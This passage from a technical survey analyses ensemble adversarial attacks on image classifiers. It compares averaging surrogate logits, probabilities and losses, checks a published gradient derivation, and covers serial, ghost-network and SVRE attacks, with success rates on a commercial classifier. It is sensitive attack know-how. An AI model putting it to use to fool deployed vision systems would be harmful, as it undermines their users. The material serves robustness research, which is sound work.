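*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes equal weights as the usual choice for all three methods. With equal weights, the fusion method alone determines how hard the attack pushes on each surrogate. The table shows the result for two surrogates, A and B, and two classes. Each figure is the size of the residual on the true label in an untargeted attack, or on the chosen label in a targeted one. The residual on the other class has the same size and the opposite sign.

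| Probability of the label (A, B) | Losses (A, B) | Logits (A, B) | Probabilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.90 | 0.005, 0.050 | 0.016, 0.016 | 0.005, 0.048 |
| 0.99, 0.50 | 0.005, 0.250 | 0.046, 0.046 | 0.007, 0.168 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.005, 0.495 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.010, 0.010 |
| 0.50, 0.01 | 0.250, 0.495 | 0.454, 0.454 | 0.490, 0.019 |
| 0.10, 0.01 | 0.450, 0.495 | 0.484, 0.484 | 0.818, 0.090 |

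In the third row, treated as an untargeted attack, surrogate A still recognises the image with 99% confidence, while B already gives a wrong label. Averaging losses puts 99 times as much weight on B as on A, so the attack uses nearly the whole step on the surrogate it has already fooled. This happens because the cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, so the attack can always raise the average by making a wrong surrogate more wrong. The loss is also almost flat near $p = 0.99$, so a small change in A's logits raises it very little.

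In this row, averaging logits gives both surrogates a weight of 0.25, and averaging probabilities gives both a weight of 0.01. The two attacks would move the image in exactly the same way, because a factor common to all surrogates cancels out of the step in FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

That tie occurs because the two probabilities sum to 1. With averaged probabilities, the push on a surrogate is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.5 and is small near 0 and 1. In the second row, the push is 25 times as strong on the undecided surrogate as on the confident one. In the last row, where the attack has fooled both surrogates, the push is nine times as strong on the one closer to classifying the input correctly again. Averaging probabilities therefore pushes only weakly on a surrogate that the attack has thoroughly fooled, but also on one that is still very confident in the correct class.

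At the start of an untargeted attack, all surrogates usually give the true label a high probability. The changing weights in the probability formula are then close to the fixed ones, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging losses (first row). Both push hardest on the least confident surrogate. This fits the one-step results of Dong and colleagues, in which averaged losses and averaged probabilities were half a point apart and averaged logits did better than both. It also supports the argument in the first version of their paper that averaged logits treat the surrogates more equally.

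It's less certain that continuing to attack an already fooled surrogate is wasteful. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tested attacks on a defence that combines four networks, with the attacker holding all four. Maximising the mean of the four losses worked slightly better than picking one network at random at each step, given enough steps, and much better than maximising only the largest loss. The largest loss belongs to the network that is already most wrong, so the poor result from maximising it agrees with the arithmetic above. But clipping each network's loss, which would stop a badly fooled network from adding to the gradient, weakened the attacks. The comparison did not measure how well the images transferred to a fifth network.

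The imbalance also depends on the loss function. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues minimised $-\log(1 - p_y)$ instead of maximising the cross-entropy. This loss grows without limit as a surrogate's probability for the true label approaches 1, and flattens out once the surrogate is wrong. Averaging it over the surrogates gives a residual of size $w_k\,p_{k,y}$ on the true label. In the third row that is 0.495 for A and 0.005 for B, so nearly all of the step comes from A, which still classifies the image correctly. The weakness of averaged losses in untargeted attacks therefore comes from combining them with the cross-entropy. Changing the loss in this way makes no difference when the attack averages probabilities. Both $-\log P$ and $-\log(1-P)$ depend on the image only through $P$, so their gradients are parallel, and an attack that lowers $P$ takes the same normalised step with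 either.

### The step in a targeted attack

A targeted attack has to raise the probability of the chosen label, so the surrogate that most needs to change is now the one that gives that label the lower probability. In the fourth row, A gives it 0.5 and B only 0.01. Averaging losses pushes twice as hard on B as on A, as the attacker would want. Averaging logits pushes equally on both, at about 0.45 each. Averaging probabilities pushes 25 times as hard on A as on B.

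The start of a real targeted attack is more extreme. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) used the target labels supplied with the images of the 2017 competition. In a test with DenseNet-121 as the victim, these labels had an average probability of about nine in a million on the unaltered images. Suppose one surrogate starts at one in ten thousand and another at one in a million. Averaging probabilities then pushes 100 times as hard on the first surrogate as on the second, while the other two methods push almost equally on both. If the second surrogate stays near its starting point, the imbalance grows until the first one's probability reaches 0.5, then shrinks.

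The earlier four-surrogate example, in which three surrogates give the chosen label a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, shows the late stage of the same process. Averaging probabilities gives a residual on that label of 0.033 for each of the three and 0.0004 for the fourth. Averaging losses gives 0.025 for each of the three and 0.25 for the fourth.

The formulas suggest that averaging probabilities is the worst choice for targeted attacks and that averaging losses is at least as good as averaging logits. Fooling all the surrogates evenly should also help an image transfer to other models, but the formulas cannot prove this because they describe only the surrogates.

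Tests on targeted attacks are scarce. The FatFingers result agrees with the prediction about losses and probabilities but doesn't cover logits. Cai and colleagues compared all three methods and reported that averaging losses fooled the victim about as often as the other two, or more often. They noted that earlier papers had ranked logits above losses. The disagreement may come from the type of attack, since Dong and colleagues tested untargeted attacks.

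However, the test by Cai and colleagues is an imperfect check of the formulas. It used 100 images, 20 surrogates and one victim, VGG-19, and two of the surrogates were also VGG networks. Their attack also starts from equal weights, then raises or lowers one weight at a time, queries the victim and keeps whichever image does better against it. This search could make up for a poor fusion method.

Their choice of loss matters too. For averaged losses and averaged logits they mainly used a margin loss, which is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the chosen label, with a floor at $-\kappa$:

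$$\mathcal{L}(l, y^{*}) = \max\Big(\max_{c \neq y^{*}} l_c - l_{y^{*}},\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The margin loss has a residual of +1 on the strongest rival label, −1 on the chosen label and 0 elsewhere. Once the chosen label leads by $\kappa$, the residual is 0 everywhere. With averaged losses, each surrogate therefore contributes its full residual until it reaches the margin itself, and then nothing. With averaged logits, all surrogates stop contributing when the average reaches the margin. If $\kappa$ is 10 and the chosen label leads by 30 in one surrogate but trails by 5 in the other, the average lead is 12.5 and the attack stops with one surrogate not fooled. Averaging losses therefore has an advantage here too, but for a different reason than with the cross-entropy. Cai and colleagues found that the two loss functions performed about equally well in their attack, which suggests that the ranking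 doesn't rest on the margin loss alone.

Papers on targeted attacks nonetheless adopted averaged logits. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) did so based on a comparison by Dong and colleagues that used untargeted attacks.

### Which objective bounds which

The three objectives are also related in size. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, so its value at an average of several sets of logits is never more than the average of its values. The negative logarithm is convex too, and this gives the same inequality for probabilities, the one that FatFingers used. At every image, then,

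$$J_{\text{logits}} \le J_{\text{losses}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{probabilities}} \le J_{\text{losses}}.$$

The averaged-logit loss and the averaged-probability loss have no fixed order between them. With two classes and equal weights:

| True-label probabilities | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.308 |
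| 0.01 and 0.5 | 2.393 | 1.366 | 2.649 |

As in the earlier example with "dog" and "cat", averaging logits preserves more of a surrogate's confidence than averaging probabilities does. The loss on averaged logits is therefore smaller than the loss on averaged probabilities when the confident surrogate is right, and larger when it is wrong.

In an untargeted attack, a high mean loss can be misleading. The 2.308 in the middle row is about what two surrogates would produce if each gave the true label a probability of 0.1, but here one of them still gives it 0.99. Raising either of the other objectives is safer because, by these inequalities, the mean loss must be at least as high. Averaging probabilities also limits the probability that each surrogate can give the true label. If the average over four equally weighted surrogates is 0.05, none of them can give it more than 0.2.

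In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a low loss, a low average of the losses guarantees that the loss on each surrogate is also limited. If the mean of four losses is 0.1, no single loss is above 0.4, so every surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of at least 0.67. A low loss on the averaged logits guarantees much less. With two classes, if the chosen label leads by 12 in one surrogate and trails by 2 in the other, the averaged-logit loss is 0.007, but the second surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 0.12.

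The gap between averaged losses and averaged logits has an exact form. Within each surrogate the logits equal the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant, so

$$J_{\text{logits}} = J_{\text{losses}} - D, \qquad D = -\log \sum_c \prod_k p_{k,c}^{\,w_k}.$$

$D$ measures how much the surrogates disagree. It is zero when they all give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. An untargeted attack on averaged logits maximises the mean loss minus $D$, which steers it towards images that the surrogates get wrong in the same way. A targeted attack on averaged logits minimises the same quantity, so it can lower its objective by making the surrogates disagree, which gains the attacker nothing. The squared-error formula of Yao and colleagues splits the expected loss in the same way. They regard the disagreement term as useful to the attacker, but averaging logits leaves it out of the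 untargeted objective.

All of these bounds apply to the finished image and the known surrogates. They don't show which method makes the most progress in ten steps, and they don't cover a victim model outside that set.

### The scale of the logits

Two surrogates can agree on every label and still have logits of very different sizes, because doubling all of a network's logits makes it more confident without changing its predicted label. The scale of each surrogate's logits affects their average. Suppose that in an untargeted attack with two classes, the true label's logit is 6 below the other label's in surrogate A and 4 above it in surrogate B. The average difference is −1, so the combined classifier is wrong, although B gives the true label a probability of 98%. If B's logits were twice as large, the average difference would be +1 and the combined classifier would be right.

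The scale of a network's logits also affects the gradient through the matrix $\partial l_k/\partial x$. If the logits double, their response to each pixel doubles too, so the matrix is twice as large. Averaging logits gives all surrogates the same residual, so it treats them equally at the logits, but a surrogate whose logits are doubled contributes twice as much to the gradient at the image.

Early in an untargeted attack, averaging losses has the opposite bias, toward the surrogate with smaller logits. Suppose two surrogates are identical except that the second's logits are doubled, so the true label leads by 4 in the first and by 8 in the second. Their residuals are proportional to 0.018 and 0.0003. Although doubling the logits also doubles their Jacobian, the second surrogate still contributes about 27 times less to the gradient. Once the attack has thoroughly fooled both surrogates,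 their residuals are nearly equal, and the second contributes about twice as much.

The same problem is clearer in object detection, where models locate objects in an image as well as naming them. Different detectors use different loss functions with widely varying values, so a plain average is mostly the loss of whichever detector has the largest values. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) therefore sets the weights for each image and target to balance the losses, aiming for an attack that succeeds on every surrogate. The paper contrasts detectors with classifiers, which it describes as sharing the cross-entropy loss and giving similar loss values. But as the table of residuals shows, even when classifiers share a loss function, averaging their losses can push 99 times as hard on one as on another.

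The weights don't carry over from one method to another. With averaged losses, $w_k$ only multiplies surrogate $k$'s residual, but with averaged logits it also changes $q$, so raising one surrogate's weight changes the residual of all the others. Weights tuned for averaged logits, such as those TsAIL used in the competition, therefore have no particular meaning for averaged losses.

When the loss is linear in the logits, the choice between averaging logits and averaging losses disappears. If $\mathcal{L}(l) = a \cdot l + b$, then

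$$\sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{L}(l_k) = \mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big),$$

and both methods give every surrogate the residual $w_k a$. A targeted attack that simply maximises the logit of the chosen label is an example. The margin loss is linear in stretches, so the two methods coincide as long as all surrogates have the same strongest rival label and none has reached the margin. The cross-entropy becomes nearly linear once a surrogate is confidently wrong, because $-\log p_y$ is then close to the leading wrong label's logit minus the true label's. In the last row of the table of residuals, the figures for losses and logits already differ by less than 0.04. The two methods therefore differ most while some surrogates are still right and others are wrong.

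### Checking a published derivation

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) also derives gradients for the three methods, in Appendix D, and uses them to explain why some methods transfer better. Its formulas differ from the ones above for two of the three methods. The table gives both versions for class $c$ of surrogate $k$ with equal weights. Here $\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m p_{m,c}$ is the average probability of the class, and $y_c$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for every other class.

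| Average taken over | Appendix D | Derived from the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | $p_{k,c} - y_c$ | $\frac{1}{K}(p_{k,c} - y_c)$ |
| Logits | $\bar{p}_c - y_c$ | $\frac{1}{K}(q_c - y_c)$ |
| Probabilities | $(\bar{p}_c - y_c)\,p_{k,c}(1 - p_{k,c})$ | $\frac{p_{k,y}}{\sum_j p_{j,y}}(p_{k,c} - y_c)$ |

The formula for losses is right. Zhang and colleagues add the losses without weights, which explains the missing $1/K$, and a common factor doesn't change the gradient's direction.

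The formula for averaging logits uses the average of the surrogates' probabilities where it should use $q$, the softmax of their averaged logits. The average can be far from $q$. In a two-class problem, if two surrogates give a label probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the average is 0.255 but $q$ is 0.09. The formula correctly gives every surrogate the same residual, so with two classes the mistake changes only the length of the gradient. With more classes, it also changes the relative weights of the wrong labels in the gradient.

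The formula for probabilities in Appendix D is wrong because the entries of its residual don't sum to zero. They must, since adding the same constant to all of a surrogate's logits doesn't change its probabilities. In the earlier three-class example, with logits (4, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0), the formula gives the first surrogate −0.0504, 0.0426 and 0.0004, which sum to −0.007. The correct entries are −0.103, 0.090 and 0.012, which sum to zero apart from rounding. The mistake seems to come from applying the softmax derivative again to $\bar{p}_c - y_c$, which already has the form of a derivative with respect to logits, and from ignoring each logit's effect on the other classes. For the true label, the formula still gives the correct ratio between surrogates, because its entry and the correct one are both proportional to $p_{k,y}(1-p_{k,y})$.

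Zhang and colleagues' explanation wouldn't hold even with correct formulas. They argue that the factor $p_{k,c}(1-p_{k,c})$ is less than 1 and so makes the gradient weaker for averaged probabilities than for averaged logits. But a sign step removes the part of the factor that all surrogates share, and the part that differs between them changes their relative weight, which isn't the same as weakening the gradient. Their printed momentum algorithms add up raw gradients without first normalising them, so a change in gradient size from one step to the next could matter, but a gradient ten times weaker at every step would still produce the same image. The gradient also isn't always weaker. In the last row of the table of residuals, surrogate A gets 0.818 when probabilities are averaged and 0.484 when logits are averaged.

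The paper also concludes that averaging logits yields a much stronger gradient than averaging losses. Its own formulas contradict this, because $\bar{p}_c - y_c$ is exactly the mean of $p_{k,c} - y_c$ over the surrogates. With the correct $q$ in place of $\bar{p}$, averaging logits can give a smaller residual than averaging losses. For two surrogates with true-label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the residual is 0.046 on each surrogate with averaged logits, while its mean is 0.128 with averaged losses.

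As they point out, averaging logits brings information from the other surrogates into each surrogate's gradient, since $q$ depends on all of them. Their argument also covers averaged probabilities, but there the other surrogates enter only through the sum in the denominator, which is the same for every surrogate and cancels in the step.

From this analysis, Zhang and colleagues rank attacking one surrogate at a time first, followed by averaging logits, then probabilities, then losses. They report that their experiments confirm this order. The gradients don't imply this order, so the ranking depends entirely on the measured success rates.

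## Retesting the ranking, and attacking one model at a time

To measure the ranking, Zhang and colleagues crafted untargeted adversarial examples on ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet at once, all of them convolutional networks. They used MI-FGSM with the cross-entropy loss, 10 iterations and the usual perturbation cap of 16/255. The victims were VGG-19, ResNeXt-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, a type of network absent from the surrogates. Averaging logits fooled the four victims on an average of 82.3% of images, compared with 72.4% and 73.5% for the other two averaging methods.

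Averaging logits therefore led by about nine or ten points, compared with 3.4 and 6.2 points in the MI-FGSM experiment of Dong and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues rank averaging probabilities above averaging losses, but those two methods were only 1.1 points apart, and their order differed between the two experiments by Dong and colleagues. This gives little reason to prefer either for untargeted attacks.

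Cai and colleagues found averaged losses at least as good as averaged logits or probabilities in targeted attacks, but their attack also queries the victim. They plot each fusion method's fooling rate against the number of queries. Only the start of each curve, before the victim's answers affect the attack, measures transfer in the sense used by Dong and colleagues. Later points also measure how well the search over weights corrects a poor image. With 100 images, the sampling error on each curve is about four points at a fooling rate of 80%. The test casts doubt on a general rule that averaging logits is best, but it is too small to establish that averaging losses is.

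### One surrogate per step

All three averages require a gradient from every surrogate at every step. With four surrogates and ten steps, that is 40 backward passes per image. When averaging logits or probabilities, no backward pass can start until every surrogate has produced its output, because each residual depends on the combined output.

A serial attack instead uses one surrogate at each step. If $k(t)$ is the surrogate whose turn it is at step $t$, the attack without momentum is

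$$x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{k(t)}(x^{*}_t, y)) \,\}.$$

Ten steps then take ten backward passes, however many surrogates the attacker has, and there is no fusion step. Each surrogate influences the next through the updated image and, with momentum, through the running sum of gradients.

*Strength in Numbers* had already tried attacking one randomly chosen network at each step, against a defence made of four networks that the attacker had access to. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, applied the idea to victim networks the attacker could not see, and called it a "longitudinal ensemble". They wanted to attack far more networks than averaging could handle. Competition entries had generally combined ten at most because of the computation required, and training many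 different networks also takes a lot of computation.

Their ghost networks are random variations on one trained network. In networks without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, they switched off a small random share of the units throughout the network. In networks with skip connections, they multiplied each connection by a random number close to 1. They set the size of these changes so that the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 10%. The attacker draws a new variation whenever one is needed and never trains or stores it.

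Li and colleagues used each of six trained networks to craft untargeted adversarial images from 5,000 photographs that all nine networks in the study had classified correctly. Each attack took ten steps of size 1, with the perturbation capped at ε = 8. The table gives black-box success rates in percent, averaged here over the six networks, and computation relative to attacking one network.

| Networks attacked | Cost | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
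|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 1 | 12.0 | 23.7 |
| One ghost network, the same at every step | 1 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| Ten ghost networks, one per step | 1 | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Ten ghost networks, all averaged at every step | 10 | 18.8 | 33.9 |
| 100 ghost networks, ten new ones averaged at every step | 10 | 29.7 | 44.3 |

In this experiment, a single ghost network was a much worse surrogate than the original network because the disturbance damaged it. Using ten ghost networks in series, one per step, worked better than using the original and took no extra computation. Averaging ten at every step worked better still, by 3.2 points with MI-FGSM, but took ten times as much computation. That lead ranged from 0.3 points when the starting network was Inception v3 to 5.1 points when it was ResNet-50.

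Li and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They first averaged three trained networks at every step, then replaced each of the three with its own series of ten ghost networks, which took the same amount of computation. With MI-FGSM, this raised the average success rate over all nine networks from 46.8% to 54.3%. That average appears to include the surrogates themselves, so these rates are not comparable with the black-box rates in the table.

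### What a serial attack changes in the step

Averaged losses can push 99 times as hard on one surrogate as on another. A serial attack with plain sign steps avoids this imbalance because each surrogate moves the image by the same amount on its turn. In MI-FGSM, normalising each gradient has a similar effect, since every surrogate adds the same amount to the running sum.

A serial attack also removes the extra influence that averaging logits gives to surrogates with larger logits, because it equalises the size of each surrogate's gradient with respect to the image. This might help it do better than averaging logits, but an attacker could get the same benefit by normalising each surrogate's gradient and then averaging, which Zhang and colleagues did not include in their comparison. If their experiments left out the serial attack's normalisation, as their printed algorithms do, surrogates with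 larger gradients would still have dominated the running sum.

Serial steps can also undo one another. Suppose four surrogates disagree about which way to move a pixel as often as they would by chance, which is roughly what gradients at right angles imply. After one turn each, without momentum, the pixel is back where it started in 3 cases out of 8, two steps away in half of the cases, and four steps away in the remaining eighth, for an average of 1.5 steps. Four updates on the averaged gradient move the pixel four steps if the direction of the average stays the same.

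The serial attack therefore makes its largest changes to the pixels on which the surrogates agree. This may help the attack transfer to another network, but it also leaves more of the allowed change unused. Averaging takes the full step on every pixel, even where the surrogates are almost evenly split. The table from Li and colleagues is consistent with the unused allowance weakening the attack, though their averaging attack also used ten times as many gradients.

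### A serial attack that beat averaged logits

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the serial attack was the strongest of the four. It fooled the victims on 85.2% of images, 2.9 percentage points more than averaged logits. They suggest that attacking one network at a time is a greedy strategy, which makes faster progress than pursuing several objectives together when the number of iterations is small. They also suggest that the serial attack captures more of what matters in an image. Their evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a single bird photograph. In a map of the parts of the photograph that most influence the classifier, the region was larger for the serial attack than for averaged logits.

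The comparison also depends on how they counted iterations. If each of the ten iterations used one surrogate, the serial attack beat the averaging attacks with 10 backward passes to their 40. But Zhang and colleagues write that their method, unlike another serial method, uses all the models in each iteration. On that reading, the serial attack took one step on each of the four surrogates per iteration, so it changed the image 40 times while the averaging attacks changed it 10 times. Both would then need 40 backward passes, and the serial attack would save no computation.

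The serial attack's extra steps could explain part of its lead. Ten steps of 1.6 can just reach the cap of 16. Forty steps of that size could cover four times the distance, so many more pixels would end at the edge of the allowed range, even if some steps cancelled. In their single-surrogate tests, moderately larger steps improved several momentum attacks. A fair test would give averaged logits 40 steps of the same size or cut the serial attack's step size to a quarter.

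Zhang and colleagues also found that the order of the surrogates matters. With a fixed order, each network always follows the same predecessor, and the same network ends every round. When they drew a new random order during the attack, which they call model shuffle, the success rate rose from 85.2% to 87.8%. This is a gain of 2.6 points, although the paper's text gives it as 1.6.

Shuffling helped less against defended victims. In a separate test, they removed their improvements one by one from an attack that combined them all. Removing the shuffle lowered success by 0.1 to 1.3 points on five defences, including adversarial training and a network that cleans images before classifying them. They had already removed five other improvements by then, so the shuffle's effect might have been different in the full attack.

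The serial attack with a fixed order has only a small lead over averaged logits, and another change reverses it. Many attacks randomly transform the image before computing the gradient, to keep the result from depending on exact pixel positions. Usually all the surrogates see the same transformed image. Zhang and colleagues gave each surrogate its own random transformation, such as a shift, a rotation or added noise. This raised the rate for averaged logits from 82.3% to 86.5%, 1.3 points above the serial attack with a fixed order and 1.3 points below the shuffled one. The other two averages gained only 0.7 and 1.5 points.

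### Changing the surrogates from step to step

An attacker can use a few surrogates at each step, rather than one or all of them, and change the choice as the attack goes on. The compute per step then depends on how many surrogates the step uses, so the pool can grow without making the attack slower. With a pool of 20 and four per step, ten steps take 40 backward passes and use each surrogate twice on average. Averaging all 20 at every step takes 200 passes.

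The last two rows of the ghost-network table show what this can gain. Both attacks averaged ten ghost networks at each step and needed the same amount of computation. The first used the same ten throughout, while the second drew ten new ones at each step, or 100 in all. With MI-FGSM, the change raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 44.3%. The gain was unusually large when ResNet-152 was the starting network (41.9% to 64.9%), but the average across the other five still rose from 32.3% to 40.2%.

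The earlier calculation for perpendicular gradients suggests why variety helps. The sum of four surrogates' gradients had a cosine of 0.04 with the victim's gradient, and for 20 surrogates the cosine is about 0.09. Momentum lets an attack combine the gradients of those 20 over several steps, whereas reusing the same four surrogates mostly adds the same gradients again. The calculation assumes that each surrogate's gradient changes little from step to step and that ghost networks differ from one another as much as separately trained networks do. Variations on one network probably share more of its weaknesses, so the gain from rotating through separately trained networks could be larger or smaller than the one Li and colleagues measured.

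Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that using every surrogate in each iteration works better. They added their improvements to the stochastic serial attack, a 2022 method that picks a random subset of the surrogates at each iteration, and compared it with their own attack, which uses all the surrogates. The subset version did worse on six of seven victims, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and tied on the seventh.

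The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues enlarged the pool while keeping the computation per step constant. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks that used all or part of a fixed pool in each iteration, so the subset version probably computed fewer gradients. Using a smaller subset saves time but makes the attack somewhat less successful, and an attacker can use that time for a larger pool or more steps. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which attack would succeed more often with the same amount of computation.

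### Why the tests disagree

The three comparisons of logits, probabilities and losses differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Dong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Untargeted | Untargeted | Targeted |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Margin |
| Steps | 10, with MI-FGSM | 10, with MI-FGSM | 10 for each image sent to the victim |
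| Surrogates | 3 large convolutional networks | 4 convolutional networks, small and large | 20, mostly convolutional |
| Victims | 4, each held out in turn | 2 convolutional networks and 2 transformers | VGG-19 |
| Images | 1,000 | 10,000 by default | 100 |
| Queries to the victim | None | None | Yes |
| Best average | Logits | Logits | Losses, or a tie |

The residuals favour averaged losses in targeted attacks but not in untargeted ones, so the type of attack is the most likely reason for the disagreement. But Cai and colleagues also changed the loss function, the number of surrogates and the access to the victim, so their result can't isolate the effect of attack type.

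The margin loss probably matters less. Averaging logits is equivalent to averaging losses where the margin loss is linear, which can turn a lead for logits into a tie. But averaging losses gains an advantage only after some surrogates have reached the margin.

Using 20 surrogates may also have narrowed the differences between methods. With that many, Cai and colleagues report almost perfect targeted fooling rates once their attack had made its queries. When every method succeeds on nearly every image, it is hard to tell which is better. The other two studies used three or four surrogates and had success rates between 65% and 88% on most victims, so differences between methods were easier to detect.

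Both untargeted studies ranked the same method first, but its margin was more than twice as large in Zhang and colleagues' test. One possible cause is their mix of surrogates. ResNet-18 and MobileNet are much smaller than ResNet-101, and if they are also less confident in the correct label, an attack that averages losses or probabilities will at first work mainly against those two, while averaging logits would spread the attack more evenly. The three surrogates in each of Dong and colleagues' tests were all large networks, so this imbalance was probably smaller there. The transformer victims are another possible cause, but Zhang and colleagues report only the average over all four victims, so their results don't show whether the gap was wider on ViT and Swin than on VGG-19.

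The number of steps might also matter, but all three studies used ten. Averaged logits and averaged losses give nearly the same gradient once all the surrogates are confidently wrong, so a longer attack spends more of its steps where the choice between them makes little difference. These studies didn't test whether that narrows the gap on unseen victims. It may not, because by then the image may already depend on the early steps, which moved it towards whichever wrong label the surrogates first agreed on.

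Settings unrelated to fusion can change success rates by more than the gap between the three averaging methods. With a single VGG-16 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues raised I-FGSM's average success from 36.1% to 51.6% by changing only its settings. MI-FGSM gained much less, going from 55.6% to 56.7%. Tuning the settings of five attacks raised their average success against Google's commercial image classifier from 23.6% to about 35%, measured on 100 images per attack.

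The best settings can differ between fusion methods, as they do between attacks. Both untargeted studies ran every average for ten steps, and Zhang and colleagues' serial attack may have taken 40, so part of any lead could come from a number of steps that suits one method better than another. Settling the ranking would require running all three averages and the serial attack on the same surrogates, in both untargeted and targeted attacks, with the same number of backward passes for each method and a step size chosen separately for each.

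## Reducing the variance between surrogate gradients

Dong and colleagues asked whether an attack should average its surrogates' logits, probabilities or losses. Xiong and colleagues (preprint 2021, CVPR 2022) asked how much the differences between surrogates harm the averaged gradient, whichever of these is averaged. They extend the analogy with training by treating the attack as an optimiser and the surrogates as its batch of examples. If the surrogates' gradients differ widely, they argue, the averaged direction becomes less accurate and the attack settles in a poor local optimum that suits the surrogates but no other network. To address this, they propose the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE).

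As evidence of disagreement, they give a grid of cosines between the signs of different networks' gradients on one sampled image, and describe the values as extremely low. One image is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the near-orthogonality that Liu and colleagues (2016) found. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found mean cosines between gradient signs of only 0.006 among three surrogates and 0.005 among four. For sign vectors, a cosine of 0.005 means that two networks agree on whether to raise or lower a pixel value about 50.3% of the time.

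### How far the average lies from each surrogate

The cosine of 0.5 calculated earlier for four perpendicular gradients generalizes to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ of them, which gives 0.58 for three and 0.22 for twenty. It would take about 100 surrogates to lower the cosine to 0.1, which is close to the near-orthogonality that Liu and colleagues conjectured for four.

Their own results fit an angle of 60 degrees better than a nearly perpendicular one. After a single untargeted step along the gradient of four surrogates, at a root mean square change of 17, each surrogate labelled only 1% to 17% of the images correctly. A step almost perpendicular to a network's gradient should do little more than random noise, and with noise of roughly that size the networks labelled 78% to 94% of images correctly.

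The average is therefore a usable direction for every surrogate. Xiong and colleagues address the variance of the individual gradients, meaning their distance from that average. If each of the four gradients has length 1, their average has length 0.5, and each lies 0.87 away from it. Three quarters of each gradient's squared length is specific to one network, so a step along the gradient of one randomly chosen surrogate is mostly in a direction that the others don't share.

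### The optimiser that SVRE borrows

Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang published stochastic variance reduced gradient descent (SVRG) in 2013 as a way to train models. Training minimises the average of a loss $f_i$ over $n$ examples, and the exact gradient of that average requires a pass over all of them. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly drawn example per step, which is cheap but noisy. SVRG computes the exact gradient once, at a snapshot $\tilde{w}$ of the model's weights, and then takes many cheap steps. At each one it draws an example $i$ and uses

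$$\nabla f_i(w) - \nabla f_i(\tilde{w}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f_j(\tilde{w}).$$

Averaged over the random draw, this estimate equals the exact gradient at the current weights $w$. While $w$ is close to $\tilde{w}$, the first two terms nearly cancel for every example, so the estimate hardly depends on which one is drawn. The method saves computation when $n$ is large, because it replaces most of the full passes with steps that need only two gradients.

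### One iteration of SVRE

SVRE puts surrogates in place of examples and the image in place of the weights. Each outer iteration starts from the current adversarial image $x^{*}_t$ and computes the gradient of the whole ensemble there, $g^{\text{ens}}_t$, which serves as the snapshot. The attack then copies the image to $\tilde{x}_0 = x^{*}_t$, sets an inner running sum $\tilde{G}_0$ to zero and takes $M$ inner steps. At each inner step it draws a surrogate $k$ at random and computes

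$$\tilde{g}_m = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde{x}_m, y) - \big(\nabla_x J_k(x^{*}_t, y) - g^{\text{ens}}_t\big).$$

The bracket is the correction term. It measures how far surrogate $k$ differed from the ensemble at the snapshot, and the formula subtracts that difference from the surrogate's gradient at the new point. The result enters the inner sum, and the inner image moves:

$$\tilde{G}_{m+1} = \mu_2 \cdot \tilde{G}_m + \tilde{g}_m, \qquad \tilde{x}_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, \tilde{x}_m + \beta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde{G}_{m+1}) \,\}.$$

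After $M$ steps the attack throws the inner image away and keeps only the sum. It adds that sum to a second, outer momentum buffer and moves the real image once:

$$G_{t+1} = \mu_1 \cdot G_t + \tilde{G}_M, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1}) \,\}.$$

Xiong and colleagues set both decay factors to 1, both step sizes to 1.6 and $M$ to four times the number of surrogates, and ran ten outer iterations.

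The table shows the second inner step for two surrogates, A and B, and an image with three pixel values. The first inner step always follows the ensemble's gradient exactly, because $\tilde{x}_0 = x^{*}_t$ and the two gradients of the drawn surrogate cancel. All three pixels therefore move up, and the inner sum is (1, 1, 2). Suppose the attack now draws A.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
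| Gradient of A at the snapshot | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient of B at the snapshot | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ensemble gradient at the snapshot | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient of A at the inner image | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inner sum after the step | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

All three pixels move up again. Without the correction, the inner sum would be (4.5, −0.5, 3), and the second pixel would move down because of A alone.

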